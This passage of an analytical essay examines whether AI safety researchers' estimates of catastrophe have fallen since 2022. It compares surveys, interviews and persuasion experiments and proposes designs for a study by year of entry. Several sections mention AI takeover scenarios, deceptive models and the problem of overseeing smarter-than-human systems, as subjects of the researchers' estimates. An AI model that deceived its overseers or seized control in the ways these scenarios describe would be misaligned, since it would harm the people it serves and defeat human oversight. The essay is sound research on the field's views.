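Newcomers could be as worried as veterans even if only some of them came through such a filter. If a fifth did and the rest were a random sample, the newcomers' mean estimate would be about 23%, the same as in the 2020 survey, and the fourth premise would fail. To match Bensinger's 40%, about 60% of newcomers would have to come through the filter, based on the figures for the question about control. So whether newcomers are less worried than veterans depends on how worried the veterans were, as well as on how strong the filter still is.

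The calculation treats every survey answer as the respondent's actual estimate. Some people who wrote 50% may have meant only that they had no idea, and they would be no more likely than anyone else to change careers. Very worried people may also be overrepresented among respondents. In either case, actual newcomers would be less worried than the formula implies.

On the general question, 38% of the 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 researchers, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025, which was 1,100. Unlike the averages, this number doesn't depend on the opinions of those who ignored the survey, although a few of the 1,030 were presumably safety researchers already.

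Field's sample included seven safety researchers. Most came through ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, so they were probably near the start of their safety careers. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics on average slightly agreed. If these seven were typical of newcomers, the field would still be selecting strongly for people worried about catastrophic risk. They may not be typical, since Field was an ERA fellow himself and colleagues who cared about his question had the most reason to answer. But they had at least joined the field, unlike most of the conference authors.

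### Less selected or less informed

Academics' lower estimates have two common explanations. One is that fear of AI didn't lead them into their careers, so their average is a fairer guide to what technically competent people believe. The other is that they know how to build the systems but have never studied the arguments for why advanced ones might be dangerous.

Academics are a self-selected group too. People who think building powerful AI is reckless have a good reason to choose another subject, and those who stay have careers that depend on it being worthwhile. Their average estimate could be too low for much the same reason that the safety field's could be too high.

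Each side also suspects the other of ignorance. In AI Impacts' survey, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Both sides could be partly right, since the safety researchers in Field's study knew less than the other participants about some standard machine-learning concepts.

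There is modest evidence that knowledge of the subject raises estimates. In AI Impacts' survey, the median extinction estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. The higher figure is close to the 10% median among safety researchers in 2020. Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

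Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which is almost certainly a mistake. In their table, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. The share among all respondents was no more than 38%, so at most about 3% of the remaining 970 or so, who had thought about it a moderate amount, could have given such an answer, which is hardly credible. The table gives 41% as the first group's figure for extremely good outcomes, and the two numbers have probably been swapped. The correct comparison would then be 41% against 34%, which is consistent with the small difference in medians.

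Even a real difference between these groups wouldn't prove that thinking about the risk makes people more worried. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about it more because they are already concerned. An experiment could show which causes which, and Field ran a small one. He randomly gave participants one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

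Some researchers also accepted an argument without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, though nearly two thirds knew little or nothing about the term for this idea. Few conference authors were new to the subject. About two fifths of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought about it enough to have their own views or had taken a particular interest in it, and fewer than a quarter had given it little thought.

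The 2022 forecasting tournament is stronger evidence that hearing the arguments does not bring outsiders to agree with safety researchers. Grace and colleagues report that, after participants had argued for months, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. However, these estimates cover only extinction and predate ChatGPT, and the superforecasters' record comes from questions that were settled much sooner.

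Disagreement about what AI will be able to do may explain some of the rest. The academics in Field's survey doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, while the safety researchers leaned towards thinking they could. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Doubts about AGI have probably become less common as AI has improved. But between 2022 and 2023, academics' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier while their estimates of the risk barely changed, so expecting AGI sooner evidently isn't enough to make people worried.

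If academics give low estimates because they don't know the arguments for catastrophic risk, those who move into safety should become more worried as they learn them, and any fall in the field's average would be partly temporary. If they know the arguments and find them weak, their estimates should stay low. Aaronson's rise from 2% to a range of 5% to 50% fits the first explanation, but he was already working on safety when he gave the 2%, and the technology changed a great deal between the two estimates.

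## What surveys of safety researchers have found since 2023

Surveys since 2023 do not show the clear fall in risk estimates that the fifth premise predicts. The most useful recent figures come from February 2026, when 59 leaders of the field gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. Both are slightly lower than in Bensinger's 2021 survey but well above those in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey. The three surveys used different questions and selected respondents differently, and nobody appears to have published estimates broken down by the year respondents joined the field.

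### The field's leaders in 2026

The 59 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in existential risk work. Before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and they published the answers of those who gave permission. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

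The question did not mention AI, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would also count. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to cause and said most of their probability came from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Most attendees were probably thinking mainly of AI, but the survey can't show how much of the 34% they attributed to AI.

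Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if people like those alive today no longer existed. Estimates can differ widely depending on the definition used. A safety researcher who discussed the results online estimated about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. That researcher could consistently answer 35% for disempowerment and about 9% for extinction.

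On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, with a mean of −0.14. They wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power (+0.78). Only 15% named technical safety research among the three sub-fields that most needed significant extra resources, which placed it tenth of the 14.

But the question was about changes to current spending. Misaligned AI already receives much of the field's attention, so someone who considers it the greatest danger could still prefer to spend additional money elsewhere. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The same people's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 25%, so their spending priorities don't reliably show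 how worried they were.

### Did estimates rise or fall?

Comparing 2026 with the two earlier surveys gives opposite answers.

| | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Bensinger | Summit on Existential Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 75 of 135 invited | 44 of about 117 invited | 59 attendees who agreed to publication |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
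| Cause | AI, including war and misuse | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Mean | 23% | about 40% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Range | 0.1–100% | 2–96% | 5–95% |

The mean risk estimate in 2026 was about six points lower than in Bensinger's survey, and the median was five points lower. Compared with the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, the 2026 mean was 11 points higher and the median 15 points higher.

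The surveys asked different questions, which complicates both comparisons. The 2026 question covered every cause of catastrophe, so its answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's question about misaligned AI. They were lower, so the true fall since his survey could be more than six points. However, the 2026 wording would exclude pleasant but disappointing futures unless people had permanently lost power, while Bensinger's respondents could count them.

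The wording could also account for some of the rise since 2020. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked only about catastrophes involving AI, and "existential catastrophe" excludes a good future in which humanity is disempowered. The difference in deadlines, however, makes the rise look smaller. The 2026 respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2033, so a limit of 2100 probably lowered their estimates only slightly. In 2020, the mean was 12% for the next 50 years and 23% with no deadline. A limit of 2100 would have produced a mean between those two, which would make the rise since then larger than 11 points.

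Excluding MIRI's staff changes the comparison with Bensinger's survey even more. Respondents from other named organisations in *Existential risk from AI survey results* gave a mean estimate of 27.8%. The leaders surveyed in 2026 had a higher mean and almost the same median. Removing five people from the earlier survey's named group is enough to turn a fall in the mean into a rise. This comparison is not entirely fair, because it leaves out the 2021 respondents who named no organisation, and some MIRI staff or people with similar views may have answered in 2026.

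Chance could explain the fall too. The standard deviation of the 2026 answers was 24 points. If the 2021 answers were about as spread out and the field's views had not changed, random samples of 44 and 59 people would have means at least six points apart about a fifth of the time. Under the same assumptions, a gap of at least 11 points between samples of 75 and 59 would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is a less likely explanation for the rise since 2020. Differences in wording could still explain that rise, as could differences in who was invited, since none of the three groups was a random sample.

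Surveys this small could easily miss the fall the claim implies, which would be about 4 or 13 points if newcomers were typical conference authors. If answers varied as much as they did in 2026, two surveys of about 55 people each would detect a 13-point fall about four times in five. To detect a 4-point fall as reliably, each survey would need about 570 people, which is half of everyone McAleese counted in 2025.

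The summit's attendees were also leaders, and most leaders have probably worked in the field for years, so the survey probably included few of the newcomers whose effect on the average is in question. It is probably better evidence of whether veterans changed their own estimates, though only those veterans who stayed and rose to senior positions. Nobody at the summit answered below 5%, whereas the lowest answer in 2020 was 0.1%. People who consider the risk negligible may have become rarer in the field, but more likely they aren't invited to a summit on existential security.

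### The dispute over the summit's guest list

When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared views common at a few effective altruist offices. The commenter said that attendees then read memos by some of the most central people in that circle and answered a survey, and that the organisers presented the results as the beliefs of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

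An organiser accepted that the event selected for a particular outlook and said this was fair for a meeting about existential risk. The organiser disputed how much the memos had influenced the answers, saying that many attendees had probably answered before reading them or seeing the full agenda, and that many would have thought about the questions long before. The organisers had at first chosen some memos to highlight, but they soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The organiser also thought the survey had found a wide range of views among leaders.

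Another commenter replied that this missed the point because several other groups also care about existential risk: MIRI and its allies, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who study interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. One attendee thought about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

The memos seem to be a bigger problem for the spending questions than for the risk estimates. Several popular memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and attendees then supported that work more strongly than any other priority. Reading a few pages would probably have less effect on someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

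The guest list matters more for the estimates, but it isn't clear in which direction. MIRI staff and pause campaigners would probably have raised the mean, and machine-learning academics would probably have lowered it. Adding five people with the 80% mean that MIRI's staff gave in 2021 would have raised the summit's mean from 34% to nearly 38%. Adding twenty with the 16% mean of AI Impacts' conference authors would have lowered it to about 30%. The academics are more relevant to the claim, because they are one of the main sources of newcomers. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry mainly about present harms were also unlikely to attend, but many of them call their work AI ethics and would not count as part of the field anyway.

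### Conjecture's staff in 2023

The highest estimates since 2022 come from Conjecture, a London alignment company that surveyed its staff in April 2023, a year after it launched. It received 23 responses from several teams. Respondents gave a median probability of 70% (mean 59%) that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For AI catastrophes from any cause, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80% (mean 71%).

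Conjecture borrowed its wording from earlier surveys so that others could compare the results. Later that year, AI Impacts asked conference authors nearly identical questions, and the authors' median answers were 10% for loss of control and 5% for any cause. Wording therefore explains very little of the gap between the two groups. Neither survey set a deadline for these questions, though Conjecture's staff were probably thinking of this century.

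A survey of one company with a strong point of view can't represent the field. One reader recalled that Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had put the chance of doom at about 90%, and added that people tend to join organisations whose leaders agree with them. The reader thought the results would have been much the same whether or not the danger was real.

However, the survey counts against a simple version of the fourth premise. Everyone at Conjecture was a fairly recent hire, though some had worked on safety elsewhere, and most were more worried than the typical safety researcher in either 2021 survey. An organisation that recruits people who share its founders' fears can grow quickly after 2022 without weakening the entry filter. Whether the filter weakened across the whole field depends on how many recruits joined organisations like Conjecture and how many joined those that hired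 people regardless of their views on risk.

### Dissent in the 2023–24 interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer, who published the results with the safety organisation FAR AI, chose people partly for their seniority and diversity of opinion and background, and partly because they were easy to reach. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but none were available. The questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how likely that was. Many interviewees had little confidence in the probabilities they gave, and many complained that the question was unhelpful.

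Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because the interviews did not all cover the same subjects. Several people described slower disasters. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, worried that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems gradually coming to run the world for themselves while people lived on something like a wildlife reserve.

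Nora Belrose, one of the clearest dissenters, also gave low estimates. She put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more concerned that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she put at about 5%. Her estimate of risk would therefore be five times lower in a survey that covered only takeover than in one that covered extreme inequality.

Before ChatGPT came out, Alex Turner, the other interviewee who rejected the takeover story, had already published research on why AI systems might seek power, so he is not the kind of newcomer that the claim describes. By the time of the interview, he thought that many assumptions behind the story no longer held, because language models had proved good at working out from a few words what people wanted. He still considered a takeover possible, but expected that a person would have told the AI to do it.

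The interviews show that experienced researchers disagreed, but they do not show that disagreement had grown, because nobody had put the same questions to a similar group before 2022. The interviewer found more dissent than expected, but only compared with their own impression of the field. The sample would also have made dissent look more common than it was, because participants were chosen for their diversity of opinion and none came from MIRI.

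### AE Studio's survey in 2024

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran the largest of these surveys, an online questionnaire open to anyone working on alignment. About 125 people completed it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) concentrates on respondents' personality, moral values and opinions about the field, and does not report a p(doom). Over 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence arrived, though most did not expect it to arrive within five years.

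This result suggests the field isn't complacent, but it can't be converted into a probability. No earlier survey included the same question, so surveys can't show whether support has risen or fallen.

The way AE Studio recruited respondents raises doubts about who they were. In its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, it promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for every researcher who took part. Respondents directed 93 donations, 37 of them to AI Safety Camp, which runs a programme for people entering the field and was short of money at the time. One respondent had heard about the survey through the camp and took part largely for the donation, but wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Another reader expected the respondents to be junior and only loosely involved in the field.

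AE Studio replied that only seven respondents said they were involved with the camp. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation. These figures make it unlikely that outsiders dominated the sample, but people who read the forum where an open form is posted are still more likely to fill it in.

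Berg and colleagues also asked respondents both what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most respondents wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years, and they underestimated how many colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before it arrived. If researchers thought the field was gloomier than it was, some of those who now say it has "become less doomy" may only be correcting a mistaken impression.

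### Smaller surveys of safety specialists

Several other surveys since 2023 have included safety specialists, but their results are no easier to compare with results from before ChatGPT. In 2023, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in effective altruism sent questions to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. All 19 were concerned about catastrophic risks, but the survey focused on the field's shortages of talent and infrastructure and its relationship with effective altruism. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* included only seven safety researchers and measured how much respondents agreed with statements.

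CaML, a research group whose interests include the effects of AI on animals, began polling alignment researchers in 2026. *What is the alignment community thinking* polled a panel of 14 researchers, who rated their agreement with 14 statements on an 11-point scale. In July, *Community polls on alignment controversies II* polled a panel of 15, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Its new statements covered subjects such as whether safety benchmarks would become useless, and CaML later invited forum readers to respond to them too.

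A critic replied that answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what terms such as "useless" meant, but thought the polls could still give some idea of the panel's mood, especially if CaML repeated them. The polls could help test the claim only if CaML kept the same questions, and even then a panel of 15 could reveal only a very large shift.

### Comparing newcomers with veterans

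AE Studio's data come closest to allowing a comparison between the two entry cohorts. The company published anonymised answers and its analysis code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, along with an online tool for filtering respondents by experience.

About 40% of the alignment sample had been involved for at least two years, so they had joined by early 2022. About a quarter had joined within the previous year and clearly belong to the later cohort. The rest joined between early 2022 and early 2023, mostly before the end of 2022. Dividing the sample at one year of experience would therefore separate the cohorts fairly well, though the later one would contain only about 30 people. Researchers could compare the cohorts' support for a pause or their confidence in alignment research, but those opinions are only rough substitutes for p(doom).

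One reader used the tool and found that about 55% of researchers who had published an alignment paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If unpublished researchers were mostly newcomers, this is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the gap. Whether researchers have published doesn't show how long they have worked in the field, since they can publish in their first year or work for years without publishing. The unpublished group may have included more people from the camp, which would make it unrepresentative of newcomers who go straight to a lab or a government institute. The reader found this difference while browsing many questions, and among that many, some differences of that size will appear by chance. Established researchers might also oppose a pause because they work with AI companies or think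 it impractical, and still have a higher p(doom) than the newcomers who support one.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism who did not work on technical alignment. In reply to a reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company compared newer members of the movement with longer-standing ones, using several cut-offs for years of involvement. It found no significant difference in how promising the two groups considered work on AI risk. Some difference would probably have appeared if newer members were much less worried.

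Commitment may matter more than length of involvement. A researcher who analyses much larger surveys of effective altruists replied to AE Studio that highly engaged members give AI risk a higher priority than less engaged members. These surveys included more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, who ranked AI risk and biosecurity above every other cause. AE Studio answered that its respondents were also highly engaged and that it had asked a different question, about how promising each cause was. The two sides never fully settled the disagreement.

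The EA results are only indirect evidence. AE Studio deliberately excluded technical alignment researchers from this sample, so the sample left out many members who had joined the safety field out of concern about AI. The remaining newer and older members could hold similar views even if newcomers to AI safety were much less worried than its veterans.

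## Other explanations, and the data that would separate them

If a future survey found a clear fall in the field's risk estimates, the arrival of less worried newcomers would be only one possible cause. Members may have revised their estimates as AI and safety research progressed. People with extreme views may have left. Respondents may also hold the same beliefs but answer differently, because the survey's wording has changed or because giving a high number has become more embarrassing.

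A fourth possibility is that newcomers adopted the field's views after joining. This couldn't lower the average estimate on its own, but it could explain why surveys since 2023 show no clear fall, because newcomers might have arrived with low estimates and raised them before they were surveyed.

| Explanation | Early entrants | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Composition effect | Estimates stay the same | Lower than early entrants from the day they join |
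| Members revised their estimates | Estimates move after joining, up or down | Estimates move the same way over the same period |
| Newcomers took on the field's views | Estimates stay the same | Start lower, then rise towards the early entrants |
| People with extreme views left | Average moves, though nobody who stayed has changed | Average moves less, because fewer have had time to leave |
| Wording or social cost changed | Answers move, beliefs don't | Answers move by about as much at the same time |

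More than one of these explanations probably contributed, and two of them produce nearly the same pattern. If both cohorts' answers fall by ten points in a year, people may have become less worried or just more careful about what they write down, and comparing the cohorts won't show which.

### How far exposure moves people

Newcomers could take on the field's views only if hearing the arguments, or working among worried colleagues, raised their estimates substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how estimates changed over an event of about an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who ran the study with Soares, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and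 the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment both before and after the event, choosing from seven ranges.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and six went down. Those who had known least about the subject moved most. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it.)

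| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A rise of 12 points could hide the whole composition effect. If newcomers joined with the conference authors' mean estimate of 16.2% and that mean then rose by 12 points, it would reach about 28%, above the 23% that safety researchers gave in 2020.

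But the audience answered as soon as the event ended, and the study did not survey them again, so the rise may not have lasted. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. To answer the question, they also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers both times. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

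Much longer exposure had almost no effect on a group of committed sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The project brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

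The two groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics probably resisted because of how the researchers chose them. All 11 had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the 2022 forecasting tournament and had defended that figure well, so they had already considered and rejected many of the arguments. This made them more like the experts at Harvard than the beginners. Small changes in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations, as researchers call such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants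 reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

People who join the safety field are probably less settled in their views than those sceptics, and they get far more exposure than the Harvard audience did. They also work alongside people who mostly agree with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. The researchers suspect that people would treat this as a sign of new evidence rather than simply go along with the group. Either way, worried colleagues give a newcomer a reason to move towards their view, and neither experiment tested that influence.

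### Revisions and departures

Of the project's 11 participants who were already concerned, six lowered their estimates over two months and none raised them, which reduced the group's mean from 28.4% to 23.8%. That 4.6-point fall is slightly larger than the 4 points by which newcomers typical of conference authors would have lowered the field's 2020 average.

Three of the six said they had changed their estimates because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the subject more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. But the group had only eleven people, and the organisers had picked them because they expected high estimates. Some of those estimates were probably high by chance and would have fallen anyway.

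Some prominent researchers have also become more optimistic about the technical problem. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He is more optimistic partly because current models are better aligned than he had anticipated.

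The same month, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was the most optimistic he had ever been. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo. Anthropic's automated tests then found much less misbehaviour in each of its next few models, and fairly simple changes to training made a large difference. Leike gave no probability and warned that aligning systems whose work people can't understand remains unsolved.

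His colleague Evan Hubinger saw much the same evidence but emphasized a different point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but he expects the crucial difficulty to be overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Someone who always thought the danger lay in overseeing such systems has little reason to lower their risk estimate because today's chatbots behave well.

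Some estimates have also risen. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, dates the increase in his estimate to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Aaronson's estimate rose over a longer period that included ChatGPT's release and many other events. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the estimate in *My AI vibes are shifting* fell from 5% to 1%, and a reader complained that it wasn't clear how the reasons given justified such a large drop.

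An average of these cases would be misleading, because people are more likely to announce a dramatic change of mind than a small one or none. But the cases show that individual revisions can be large compared with the effect under investigation. If Dalrymple had answered a survey of 59 people before and after he changed his mind, his change alone would have lowered the survey's mean by about two thirds of a point.

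Optimism can also make people leave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough. His departure removed a low estimate of risk, which raised the field's average, whereas a pessimist's departure would lower it. If both optimists and pessimists leave, the average may barely change while the estimates become less spread out. A survey of current members will miss everyone who has left.

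### Wording and the social cost of a high number

Answers can also depend heavily on the question, as the 2023 project with 22 participants shows. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32%, and the sceptics 1%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics' median was therefore 29 percentage points higher for the broader definition of disaster and longer timeframe, and no change in the field's membership could plausibly have an effect that large.

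Risk estimates also depend on how fast respondents assume AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Most surveys of safety researchers don't specify a pace, so respondents choose their own. If respondents now assume faster progress than those in 2020 did, their estimates could be higher even if both groups would give the same estimate for any given pace.

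The social penalty for giving a high estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to measure. It may have fallen when the 2023 Statement on AI Risk made public worry more respectable, then risen again as "doomer" became an insult. It surely differs between MIRI and an AI company.

If embarrassment keeps estimates down, people should give lower numbers in public than in anonymous surveys. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered this explanation but pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. Anonymity alone therefore can't explain why his were so high. A direct test would randomly assign respondents to sign their answers or give them anonymously, and repeat the comparison every few years. The effect of wording could be tested the same way, by giving a random half of the respondents an old question and the other half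 a new one.

### What a survey by year of entry would need

The simplest useful survey would ask current members for a probability of catastrophe and the year they joined. Its size depends mainly on how much people disagree and how small a gap between the cohorts it needs to detect. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the standard deviation was 24.2 points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a gap of 10 points, the number of people needed in each cohort is

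2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24.2² ÷ 10² ≈ 92

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the gap is squared, halving it to 5 points quadruples the number of people needed per cohort to about 368, while a 20-point gap would need 23. The whole field may also disagree more than its leaders do. If its standard deviation were 30 points, a 10-point gap would need about 142 people per cohort.

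Finding 92 newcomers should be easy, but finding 92 veterans would be harder, because perhaps only 290 people from the 2022 field were still in it by 2025. At the 38% response rate of Bensinger's survey, the organisers would have to invite about 242 of them to get 92 replies. To detect a 5-point gap, they would need more veterans than the field may contain. If every veteran answered, the survey would have no sampling error, but some people always ignore the invitation, and those who reply may be the most worried.

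The survey should also record where people work, since differences between employers could be mistaken for differences between cohorts. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gives Bensinger's results for the risk from too little safety research, where the mean estimate was 70% among MIRI staff and about 19% among respondents from other named organisations. If MIRI employed 15% of the veterans in a new survey but only 5% of the newcomers, the veterans' mean would be about 5 points higher even if both cohorts gave the same average estimates within each organisation.

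That gap could be a real composition effect, caused by growth at organisations other than MIRI, or a sampling error, if the survey reached too many of MIRI's veterans. Either way, it would not show that newcomers were less worried than veterans doing the same jobs.

### Selection or persuasion

If the survey went perfectly and put veterans at 30% and newcomers at 20%, the claim would be that both cohorts arrived with these estimates because the early entry filter had selected more worried people. But the survey would give the same result if everyone had joined at 15% and the field had since persuaded them, raising newcomers' estimates by 5 points in their first couple of years and veterans' by 15 points over a longer time. In that case, the entry filter would never have changed.

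Finding no gap would be just as ambiguous. Newcomers might have joined with estimates of 15% and raised them to 30% while working with worried colleagues. In that case, the filter would have weakened, but the survey would have been run too late to detect it.

A single survey can't separate the effect of entry year from the effect of length of exposure, because one determines the other. Everyone who joined in 2019, for example, has been in the field for seven years in 2026. Neither a larger sample nor a statistical adjustment would solve this. The link between familiarity and concern in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is similarly ambiguous.

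It would help to ask people for an estimate when they join the field and again every year, even if they leave. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel like this, though not of safety researchers. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions that 264 experts and superforecasters made nine months apart. Both times, they rated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' mean rose by only 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small overall rise but not most of these individual changes.

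A panel also needs fewer people. If the correlation between people's answers in successive years were 0.8, which is only a guess, 74 people would be enough to detect an average change of 5 points. Two separate samples would need about 368 people each.

To isolate the effect of who joins the field, researchers would still have to compare newcomers' estimates, recorded when they arrive, with estimates made at the same time by the population they came from. AI Impacts could ask conference authors the same question as the newcomers in its surveys.

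Researchers could use fellowships to separate persuasion from selection more directly. If MATS asked its applicants for a probability of catastrophe as well as a ranking of risks, researchers could ask again a year later and compare the applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should have started with similar views, so any later difference would mostly come from the fellowship and what followed it. Applicants might give whatever number they thought MATS wanted, so the selectors shouldn't see the answers. Some of those who missed out would join the field another way, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller than it was.
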